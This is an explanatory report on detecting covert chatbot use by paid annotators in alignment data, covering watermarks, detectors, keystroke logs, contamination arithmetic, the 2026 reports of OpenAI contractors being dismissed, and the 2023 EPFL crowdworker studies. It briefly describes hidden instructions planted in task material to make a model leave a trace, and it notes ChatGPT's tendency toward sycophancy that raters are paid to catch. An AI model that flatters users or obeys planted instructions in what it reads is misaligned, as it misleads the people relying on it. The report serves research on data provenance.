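# Using watermarks and detectors to keep AI-written text out of alignment data

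## Alignment data and the signals that can show who wrote it

Alignment data is the material developers use to shape or check an AI model's behaviour: demonstrations of good answers, preference labels, ratings, written critiques and test items. Developers pay people for much of it because they want human judgment to steer the model and check the result. Some of those people use a language model such as ChatGPT to do the work and submit the output as their own. The developer then files AI-generated data as human data, often without knowing it.

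To keep such material out, a developer needs a provenance signal, which is any evidence of whether a person or a model produced a piece of data. The best-known kinds are text watermarks and AI-text detectors. Both work on text, which makes them awkward to use on alignment data. Much of the text in that data comes from AI models by design, and one of the most important entries for training is a single number rather than text.

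### How human work enters a model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The resulting model continues passages fluently but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and calendar facts. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, and most alignment data enters at this stage.

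The first type of alignment data is the demonstration, a prompt and a good answer to it, both written by a person. The model trains on the pair with the same next-word objective as in pretraining. Because it is trained to reproduce the answer word for word, it picks up the habits of whoever wrote it. If a worker pasted the answer from a chatbot, the model learns to imitate that chatbot.

Preference labels do a different job. A preference label records which of two or more model answers a rater judged better, or what score the rater gave. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the raters as paid annotators inside managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. Their labels train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, set out the usual training rule. Write r(x, y)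 for the score that the reward model gives to answer y for prompt x. For each label, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind. Each label therefore pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant that also multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Reinforcement learning then uses the finished reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.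 The calculation doesn't depend on who made the choice, so the same label moves the scores equally whether a worker copied it from a chatbot or thought about it for ten minutes.

Written critiques carry more information than a choice, since an annotator can name the fault in an answer. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was. Separate groups of annotators then edited the answers to fit the comments. The team used the results to train one model that writes feedback and another that revises answers in response to it, so here too the human text is what the models learn to produce.

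Developers use ratings and benchmark items to check a model. A rating might be a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between answers from an old and a new version. A benchmark item is a test question with a reference answer. Developers can now use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, to do the scoring, but Lambert notes that people still have to create the underlying benchmarks and their correct answers. AI-made material at this stage changes what the developer believes about the model, even if it doesn't change the model itself.

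Lambert judges that AI-written answers have largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, while leading laboratories still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage. A single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Developers can openly buy the cheaper kind as AI feedback, which means labels or critiques that they deliberately obtain from a model and record as AI-generated. The price difference also gives anyone paid by the task a reason to use a model without disclosing it.

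Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. A developer who pays for human labels but unknowingly receives AI labels therefore gets systematic bias, and has no record of the labels' source that would allow a correction.

How much covert AI use by raters matters depends on which role the developer wanted them to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own standards to cases that the designers have no time for. A chatbot that reproduces those standards could do this as well as a person, so the offence is mainly a broken contract. Raters may instead supply independent evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive. If five raters consult the same chatbot, the developer gets something close to one opinion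 counted five times. Or raters may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the population that the system will affect. On that view a judgment counts because of who made it, so a chatbot's choice doesn't count, however sensible it is.

### One preference record, field by field

The record below is invented, but it follows the format of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of 40,476 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators choose a whole number other than zero from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or mark both answers as invalid. They add a reason of 10 to 50 words.

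| Field | Content | Intended source | What a check can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of a scuffed wall | A person | A sentence or two |
| Answer 1 | Explains ordinary wear and suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions | An AI model | Nothing: AI-written by design |
| Answer 2 | States that any mark on a wall counts as damage | A different AI model | Nothing: AI-written by design |
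| Choice | −2 (Answer 1 is better) | The rater | One number |
| Reason | "Answer 1 separates wear from damage and gives the tenant a next step. Answer 2 sounds certain but would lead the tenant to give up a fair claim." | The rater | 10 to 50 words |

An AI-text detector run on this whole record should flag it, along with every other honest record in the dataset, because models wrote the two answers that make up most of the text. In the NVIDIA collection, an answer averages 1,695 characters, several times the length of the longest permitted reason, and where a record includes earlier turns of a conversation, models wrote the assistant's side of those too. A useful filter has to check only the prompt, the choice and the reason.

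The rater may not have written the prompt. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. An AI-written prompt in such a set is evidence about the user, not the rater. In other projects workers do write the prompts, and Lambert lists prompt writing among the main reasons developers still buy human data. Projects also differ in which other fields a person is supposed to write. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI. They first summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers, so the summary is also text that a person should have written.

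The choice is hard to attribute because it is one of six numbers, and a −2 from a chatbot is identical to a −2 from a person. It is also the field that contributes the most to training. HelpSteer2-Preference compared reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The best model, trained on choices with their strengths and on separate helpfulness ratings, scored 94.1. A model that learned to write a reason before naming the winner scored 88.1, and the same type of model scored 90.0 without the reasons, so writing them did not improve accuracy in that experiment.

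For someone checking provenance, the written reason is useful mainly as indirect evidence of whether a person chose the rating beside it, and it can mislead in either direction. A worker can ask a chatbot which answer is better and then write the reason unaided, so that human text accompanies a chatbot's choice. Another worker can compare the answers carefully and have a chatbot tidy up the reason. A detector may flag that record even though the rating, which is the part that trains the reward model, is sound.

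Ordinary quality control does not keep AI-written answers out of alignment data, and can even favor them over human ones. The HelpSteer3-Preference team allowed raters to search the web but banned language models, and its two vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Three to five independent raters scored each comparison. The team kept the three scores that agreed most closely, and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. Suppose five raters return −2, −1, 2, 2 and 2, and the three twos come from the same chatbot. The procedure keeps the twos, records perfect agreement and discards both human judgments. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that answers workers get from a language model with little effort correlate strongly with one another, sometimes more strongly than careful human answers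 do.

### Five kinds of provenance signal

Two of the signals are in the text itself. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's word choices and that anyone with the right key can detect. It can reveal only the output of models whose providers add one. An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it, without help from the provider. Both need a reasonable amount of text, so a 10-word reason offers little. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, also cite evidence that both lose much of their accuracy when someone paraphrases the text, and that passages written jointly by a person and a model are even harder to classify.

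A hidden instruction is text in the task material that people do not see. It is meant to make a language model leave a recognisable trace, such as an unusual phrase, in whatever it writes. It can work only if the worker gives the model the material that contains the instruction and the model follows it.

A behavioural record is a log of a worker's typing, copying, pasting and window switching during a task. A 200-word critique pasted all at once, seconds after the worker left the window, looks different in the log from one typed over ten minutes with corrections. The record covers how the worker made a choice as well as how they wrote the reason for it. A worker who reads a chatbot's answer off a phone and types it in by hand leaves much less evidence in the log.

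Statistical tests on labels don't need any text. They look for patterns across many answers from many workers, such as whether a worker's choices contain any information that the developer couldn't get by asking a chatbot the same questions. They provide little evidence about any single choice.

In practice, most people rely on cruder signals, such as writing style and completion speed. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about free-text data from crowdworkers. Of the 100 who had collected such data, 44 had noticed AI use. In this group, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style, 28 had noticed suspiciously fast completion, and 9 had been told by workers, while only 5 had used an automated detector. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI use more often than those with one or two, which Velutharambath and colleagues take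 as a sign that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it.

### Rejecting items, removing workers, estimating prevalence

A developer can use a signal to reject an item, remove a worker, or estimate how much of a dataset is AI-made without accusing anyone. Of the 44 researchers, 57% excluded answers they believed were AI-made, 27% kept some of these answers but labeled them, and 39% blocked workers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs over AI use. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) estimated the share of AI-generated answers in seven survey studies and found it significantly higher in those from after 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, than in those from before.

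These uses tolerate different errors, and a little arithmetic shows how. Three quantities describe the situation:

- prevalence, p: the share of items in the dataset that a model produced
- recall, r: the share of AI-produced items that the check catches
- false-positive rate, f: the share of human-produced items that the check wrongly flags

After the developer removes every flagged item, the AI-made items left are the ones that the check missed, a fraction p(1 − r) of the original dataset. The human items left are the ones that it did not flag, a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f). Residual contamination, the share of AI-produced items in what remains, is therefore

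p(1 − r) / [ p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ].

A developer might have 10,000 items, of which 30% are AI-made, the low end of the range that Velutharambath and colleagues cite for crowdworkers' writing tasks. A check with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 2,400 of the 3,000 AI-made items and wrongly flag 70 of the 7,000 human ones. The developer would keep 7,530 items, 600 of them AI-made, which lowers the AI-made share from 30% to about 8%.

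This result depends almost entirely on recall. Cutting the false-positive rate to zero would still leave residual contamination at 7.9%, while reaching 1% from the same starting point would require a recall of nearly 98%. Recall depends on how workers cheat as well as on the check itself. If the workers behind those 3,000 items copied only their choices and wrote their own reasons, a text detector would have no AI text to find, but it would still flag 1% of the human-written reasons by mistake. That would remove 70 records from honest workers and, by chance, 30 with copied choices. The filtered dataset would contain 2,970 AI-made choices among 9,900, or 30%, the same share as before filtering.

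False positives matter more when AI use is rare. If the prevalence drops to 5%, the same check catches 400 of the 500 AI-made items and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human ones. The cleaned dataset is only about 1% contaminated, but 95 of the 495 flags, or about 19%, fall on honest workers, compared with under 3% at 30% prevalence. The check is the same in both cases, so its advertised false-positive rate of 1% is not enough to work out how likely a flagged worker is to be innocent.

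If the penalty is a rejected item, a developer may accept that one flag in five is wrong, since each mistake costs only a few dollars' worth of data. Dismissing a worker calls for a stricter standard, which also has to account for how many items the worker completed. Someone who honestly completes 50 items, with a 1% chance of a false flag on each, has roughly a 40% chance of receiving at least one. Requiring three flags before acting would reduce that chance to about 1.4%, and a worker who used a model for all 50 items would still average 40 flags. These figures assume that errors are independent, which makes the check look safer than it is, because a person whose ordinary prose resembles a chatbot's may trigger the same detector repeatedly.

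Estimating prevalence tolerates more detector error than identifying individual items, because the developer can correct for errors without knowing which items they affected. If p is the prevalence, r the share of AI-written items the check flags, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of all items flagged is q = pr + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f)/(r − f). In the case with 30% prevalence, the check flags 2,470 items in 10,000, and the estimate is (0.247 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 30%. The correction requires accurate values of r and f, and at low prevalence a small error in f can change the estimate substantially. In the case with 5% prevalence, the check flags 4.95% of items, and a developer who believed the false-positive rate to be 3% instead of 1% would put prevalence at about 2.5%, half its true value. One way to measure f is to run the check on answers collected before ChatGPT's release,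 since nearly every flag on them must be false, provided that the people and tasks resemble those in the dataset under test.

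## OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI, 2026

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Internal documents obtained by 404 Media include instructions for the reviewers who catch these contractors. The reviewers read each submission and decide for themselves whether a person wrote it, without using an AI-text detector.

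### The work and the ban

Project Lily, which Cox had described a week earlier, has hundreds of contractors. Under their guide, answers should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". The contractors also check that ChatGPT is not sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree, and that it does not present itself as a person. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a rater here, because if ChatGPT tends to flatter and a contractor asks it which answer is better, the resulting label may reward the flattery that OpenAI pays contractors to find.

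Project Lily is one of several such projects, which can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to one document. Cox spoke to three people who work on them. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" had been caught among thousands of workers. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

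Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors to train AI models for its clients. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

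The evidence that dismissals happen is good. It comes from leaked documents and a few anonymous workers, but the largest employer named in the story openly describes the same practice. There is almost no evidence on how common AI use is or how often reviewers are right.

### How reviewers decide

The reviewers are contractors too. Their instructions forbid GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, and all similar tools because they "are not reliable". Reviewers also may not use AI tools, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation, for their own feedback and comments. They must judge a submission by its overall pattern rather than by a single clue. They must not tell a worker why they suspect AI, since a worker who knows the signs can hide them.

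The signs include repetitive words, chatbot-like punctuation such as frequent em dashes, and very fast completion. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether they are AI-written. One contractor told Cox that "usually the answer is yes."

Judging the overall pattern is sound advice, but it is less reliable than it seems when the clues overlap. Suppose that 10% of submissions are AI-made and that each of two clues is five times as common in those as in human work. If the clues are independent, the combination is 25 times as common in AI-made work, and a submission with both has about a 74% chance of being AI-made. If the second clue nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost nothing, and the chance is only about 36%. Repetitive wording and chatbot-like punctuation are both matters of style, so a person may naturally write with both. Completion speed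 is a more independent clue, but experienced raters are also fast.

Confidentiality, as well as reliability, is a possible reason to keep reviewers off public detectors. Mercor forbids workers to post confidential project material in third-party tools, and pasting a critique from Project Lily into a detector's website could disclose details of a real user's conversation.

### Why a count of dismissals says little

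Even an exact number of dismissals would not be enough to work out how many contractors use AI. If a project dismissed 300 of its 10,000 contractors, reviewers might have caught everyone who used AI, which would put the share at 3%. They might instead have caught only one in ten, which would put it at 30%. Or only 100 contractors (1%) might have used AI, and reviewers dismissed them along with 200 honest workers.

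The Slack discussions are not enough to distinguish these cases. People post examples that already look suspicious, so one would expect a high rate of "yes" answers even if many AI-written submissions go unnoticed. The colleagues who answer are looking for the same signs, so their agreement doesn't confirm that those signs indicate AI writing.

A company could measure its reviewers' accuracy fairly cheaply by putting submissions of known origin into the normal queue: some that people wrote under supervision, some from a chatbot, and some that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. It could then calculate the reviewers' recall (the share of chatbot submissions they flagged) and their false-positive rate (the share of supervised human work they flagged). Without such a test, any claim that reviewers are more reliable than the detectors they are not allowed to use is a guess. Reviewers might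 be more reliable, since they know the task and see many submissions from the same worker.

### The risk to honest workers

The polished submissions matter because the rules on polishing are unclear. Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* allows workers to use a language model to correct grammar and slightly adjust phrasing and tone, as long as the ideas and structure remain their own. It prohibits using one to judge the quality of model answers, supply justifications or predict what code will do. This is a sensible line because it protects the judgment the client is buying, but it is hard to enforce by reading submissions, since a critique that a person thought through and a chatbot tidied can look the same as one a chatbot wrote from scratch.

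The policy also seems to conflict with the spokesperson's statement that contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, though individual projects may well have stricter rules. A worker who relied on the general policy could still submit honest work that shows the signs reviewers look for. Mercor tells workers that it is "generally apparent" whether a person or a model wrote something, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

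Mercor may deduct hours for potential use of AI on a project that prohibits it, and the worker can dispute the deduction. Removal from a project is a heavier penalty but harder to appeal, because the project team's decision is final and support staff cannot overturn it, although the worker may ask the project lead for context. Where reviewers also keep their reasons secret, a dismissed worker doesn't know which evidence to answer.

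Some secrecy is justified, since reviewers would catch less AI-written text if every worker had a list of the signs. But secrets are hard to keep in a workforce of thousands. *Business Insider* found 85 project documents, including internal instructions, that the data-labelling company Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Cox's article has now made the signs that OpenAI's reviewers use public as well. Workers with something to hide are the most likely to study them, while honest workers whose style happens to match will keep writing as before.

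By contrast, Handshake AI, another company that recruits people to produce training data, bans all AI use, including AI-based grammar tools, unless it gives written permission. Its *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* therefore clearly covers text that a worker wrote and AI only polished. Workers must keep their drafts and notes for at least 90 days and hand them over on request. If Handshake suspects AI use, it suspends payment while it reviews the work, and it may let the worker present evidence. Drafts can support an innocent worker's case, but they aren't proof, since a chatbot can produce them too. The policy disadvantages workers who write best with a grammar checker and burdens everyone with keeping files.

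### Choices that leave no trace in the writing

Most of the signs reviewers look for are in the text. A contractor who copies only a chatbot's choice avoids all of them except working too fast, and can avoid that one by waiting before submitting. Mercor has admitted that it caught people using AI to rate outputs, so this does happen, and it may have caught only the careless ones.

Mercor's monitoring software is more likely than a reader to catch contractors who use chatbots. While a worker's timer is running, Mercor uses a program called Insightful to track time, record activity signals and take "a small number" of screenshots per hour. If it takes three an hour at random moments, and consulting a chatbot takes one minute, each consultation has about a 5% chance of appearing in a screenshot. Someone who does this 20 times has roughly a 64% chance of being captured at least once, so screenshots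 are much better at catching habitual users than occasional ones. They also miss anyone who uses a chatbot on a phone.

Dismissing a worker doesn't remove the labels they have already submitted. Someone who completed 30 comparisons a day for a month before a reviewer noticed the AI use would leave several hundred in the dataset. To protect the model, the developer has to trace those records and remove or relabel them. Handshake's policy is to reject work once it concludes that a language model produced it. Mercor lists penalties for the worker: reduced or reversed payment, then removal from projects for repeated or severe violations, and suspension from the platform in the most serious cases. These penalties are more gradual than the immediate removal its spokesperson described.

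### Boredom, pressure and sabotage

The contractor with the termination letter told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. Working conditions probably contribute to AI use among other data workers too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those with a time estimate for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These figures don't measure AI use, but workers in such conditions have an obvious reason to use a tool that produces a plausible answer in seconds, and harsher enforcement wouldn't remove that reason.

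A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. No provenance signal would catch this, because a human did make the choice. It could also do more damage than copying a chatbot's choice, which is often reasonable. A random choice between two answers contributes nothing on average, and a deliberately reversed one cancels out an honest one. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, given how many other people were rating too. Where several people rate the same comparison, discarding outliers should remove the ratings of most lone saboteurs.

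### Earlier incidents and written bans

Data-labelling companies had this problem almost as soon as ChatGPT was available. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme, Bulba Experts, was supposed to employ specialists, but internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The last of these would have given Google a model's reasoning instead of an expert's. The contributors were freelancers on Scale-owned platforms, including Remotasks and Outlier. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom the company removed came back by using a VPN to disguise their location.

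Supervisors at Scale were told to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector, whereas OpenAI's reviewers were given the opposite advice. Other memos said to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Filtering by country has a very high false-positive rate because it excludes every honest worker in those countries, and it also misses cheats elsewhere. A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. Landymore doesn't report how many AI-written entries got through, so there is no measured rate to support either the accusation or Scale's defence.

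Open datasets have relied on written bans too. In 2023 the software company Databricks told the employees who wrote its Dolly instruction dataset not to use generative AI, and the volunteer project OpenAssistant barred contributors from using ChatGPT to write answers. Databricks published its instruction with the data but did not publish a measurement of how many employees followed it. Both datasets are public, so outsiders can run a detector on them, but measuring the detector's recall would require answers from the chatbots of early 2023.

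## Experiments on crowdworkers' summaries, 2023

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, were the first to measure how many paid writers were using a chatbot. In June and July 2023, they paid crowdworkers to summarise medical papers and estimated that a language model had produced a third or more of the summaries. ChatGPT was then little more than half a year old, and the figures are now out of date, but researchers still use the same method to make such estimates.

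### Forty-six summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned $1 for condensing an abstract of about 2,000 characters from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to roughly 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

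Ready-made detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this task. Their human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for the 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. They generated 320 summaries as AI examples by giving ChatGPT the workers' instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on summaries held back from training, and 97% accurate when the abstracts had also been held back.

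The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-made, so the number flagged depends on the chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%). With a cut-off of 98%, it flagged 15 (33%). The study's headline estimate of 33–46% comes from these two results and does not account for sampling error, which makes the uncertainty much wider. The 95% confidence intervals are 31–61% for the 50% cut-off and 20–45% for the 98% cut-off.

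As a check, the researchers also logged keystrokes and pastes, which they did not give to the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of them at the stricter cut-off. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty.

Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, often phrases copied from the abstract. Stronger evidence comes from the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract. The classifier flagged 10 of these. The other three could be AI text that it missed or human text written in another window, and a paste log can't be used to tell which.

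### Why a share is easier to estimate than a single item

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on July 3, 2023, with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform built for academic research. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific. The team trained a new classifier on a larger set of 724 summaries from the 2019 project and 1,440 that they generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In validation, it caught more than 96.5% of AI summaries, and more than 99% of its flags were correct. It flagged 33.3% of the Prolific workers' summaries.

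The journal version, which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025 under the same title, gives the sample as 161 workers but keeps every estimate the same. A share of 33.3% is exactly 56 out of 168, and no whole number out of 161 rounds to it, so the estimates probably come from the larger sample.

Researchers can correct a total for a classifier's mistakes without knowing which summaries it got wrong, even when the evidence is far too weak to identify any single item. Suppose a certain adjective appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 2% of AI sentences. In 100,000 human sentences, it should appear in 100. If it appears in 290 sentences of a mixed set of the same size, about 10% of the set is AI-written, although 98% of the AI-written sentences don't contain the word.

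In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to peer reviews at AI conferences. They found the mixture of known human-written and AI-written reference texts whose adjectives best matched those in the reviews, without classifying any individual review. For ICLR 2024, where "commendable" had become almost ten times as common, they estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of review sentences.

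The EPFL researchers classified each summary, so they had to correct the share that was flagged, q, for the classifier's errors. The corrected share is p = (q − f)/(r − f), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. The flagged share would be f if nobody used AI and r if everybody did, and p is how far q lies between the two, as a fraction of the distance from f to r. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was originally used for medical screening tests. With a flagged share of 33.3%, a recall of 96.5% and, for simplicity, no false positives, the corrected share is 0.333/0.965, or 34.5%. Veselovsky and colleagues report 35.4%, with a 95% interval of 27.8% to 43.0%. They print the formula without the error rates they used, but their result fits a recall of about 94% and a false-positive rate close to zero. With a classifier this accurate, the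 correction changes the answer by only two points.

The published interval is more doubtful than the estimate because it seems to leave out uncertainty in the error rates, which the researchers had estimated from examples they partly made themselves. For 168 summaries, sampling error alone gives the flagged share a margin of about 7.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.94 makes that 7.6 points, which reproduces the published interval.

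The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries for which the keystroke log showed copied text, and 9% of the rest. Some of that 9% may come from people who retyped a chatbot's answer. If all the flagged summaries in that group were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be at least 9% and the true share of AI-made summaries about 28%. Conversely, if workers edited their AI summaries enough to bring recall down to 70%, a flagged share of 33.3% would mean that 48% were AI-made.

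### Measuring the error rates

The false-positive rate can vary sharply between similar kinds of writing, even when it is measured on text from before ChatGPT. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran the adjective method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, which they treat as human-written. The method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. They then corrected later estimates for each group separately. A developer who measured false positives on one type of task and applied the rate to another could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in AI use.

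Text from before ChatGPT can't be used to measure how much AI writing a detector misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, but gives no miss rate because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. The EPFL team could measure recall because it generated AI summaries itself. However, those summaries came straight from a chatbot under the researchers' prompts, while workers may have prompted differently or rewritten the result.

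The best current work accounts for uncertainty about detectors' error rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their model lets a detector's error rates differ between languages and kinds of page. Although uncertainty about those rates widens the interval, it runs only from 22.9% to 24.4%, because they had over five million pages and four labelled benchmarks.

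More data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the detector's error rates. With 10,000 summaries instead of 168, the margin of error in the Prolific study would shrink from 7.6 points to about one, but the gap between the 28% and 48% scenarios would remain. A weak detector magnifies errors because the correction divides by recall minus the false-positive rate (r − f). If recall is 60% and the false-positive rate is 20%, a two-point error in the flagged share becomes a five-point error in the estimate.

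### Asking, blocking paste and showing an image

On July 23, 2023, the same researchers tested whether they could reduce AI use. They assigned 720 Prolific workers at random to nine groups of about 80, combining three ways of asking with three levels of difficulty in using AI. They asked some workers indirectly, by telling them to summarise the abstract in their own words. They told others directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned them that they would be monitored. To make AI use harder, the researchers either showed the abstract as an image, so that workers couldn't copy its text, or disabled copying and pasting.

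The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The baseline rate of AI use was 27.6%, lower than the roughly one third found three weeks earlier, though the two intervals overlap. On its own, the image cut AI use by about six percentage points, disabling copy and paste by three and a half, and a direct request by slightly less than four. Combining the request with either obstacle cut AI use by almost 12 points, or roughly 43%.

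Groups of 80 are too small for ranking the individual measures, so it is safer to average each measure's effect over the groups that received it. On average, the image reduced AI use by 7.6 points, disabling copy and paste by 7.0, the direct request by 5.8 and the indirect request by 1.9. In the researchers' statistical model, the reductions were significant for all but the indirect request.

These estimates are sums of the classifier's probabilities, not counts of flagged summaries, so a summary with a 60% probability of being AI-made counts as 0.6. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of such summaries are AI-made. The reported calibration error is 0.782 even after adjustment, on a scale where zero is perfect. A two-way classifier that is right 97% of the time could not have an error much above 0.5 on the standard measure, so the figure is probably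 a mistake or uses another definition. In the earlier Prolific sample, adding probabilities gave 35.2%, close to the other estimates, which suggests that any miscalibration had little effect on the estimates.

A more serious doubt is whether the obstacles reduced AI use or only made it harder to detect. Someone who has to retype a chatbot's answer may shorten and reword it, which could lower the classifier's recall in the groups where AI use appears to fall. The experiment does not measure recall separately for each group.

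The researchers asked workers afterwards whether they had used AI, promising that an admission would affect neither pay nor account standing. Among workers who faced no obstacle to using AI, 15.8% of those given no request admitted using it, compared with 3.0% of those directly asked not to. The classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0% between the same two groups. The most likely explanation is that the request made people much less willing to confess and slightly less willing to use AI.

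The researchers also looked for two strong behavioural signs of AI use: blank lines that ChatGPT's web page added to some copied text, and completion times too short for reading the abstract and typing the summary. Only 11 of the 31 workers with at least one sign admitted to using AI. Blocking paste removes the first sign, so a developer has to choose between discouraging AI use in this way and keeping that evidence.

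Showing workers the text as an image soon became a weaker obstacle to chatbot use, because OpenAI announced in September 2023, about two months after the experiment, that ChatGPT could accept images. Software that sends selected text to a chatbot without copy and paste also appeared within months.

### Better summaries, but more alike

The researchers marked the key terms describing the participants, treatment and outcome in each abstract, and measured a summary's quality by the share of these terms it kept. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-made kept 40.1% of the terms, against 31.2% for those labelled as human. AI-made summaries also did better when the researchers identified AI use from admissions or behavioural signs. Discarding the worst summaries would therefore tend to remove human work first.

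In the journal version, directly asking workers not to use AI also reduced the share of key terms kept in their summaries by 5.8%. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the workers became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract, which is a legitimate way to summarise and tends to preserve the important words.

AI-labelled summaries also resembled one another more. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of summaries of the same abstract by the longest sequence of words they shared in the same order, allowing gaps. Similarity averaged 45.6% for AI-labelled summaries and 27.1% for human-labelled ones. Part of this gap may come from the classifier, which is most likely to catch typical AI summaries and leave unusual ones in the human group, but a difference of 18 points is probably too large for this to explain fully. For a developer who wants varied human judgments, the harm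 from this sameness outweighs the benefit of better coverage, and it can also narrow what a model learns in training.

### How far the result carries over to alignment data

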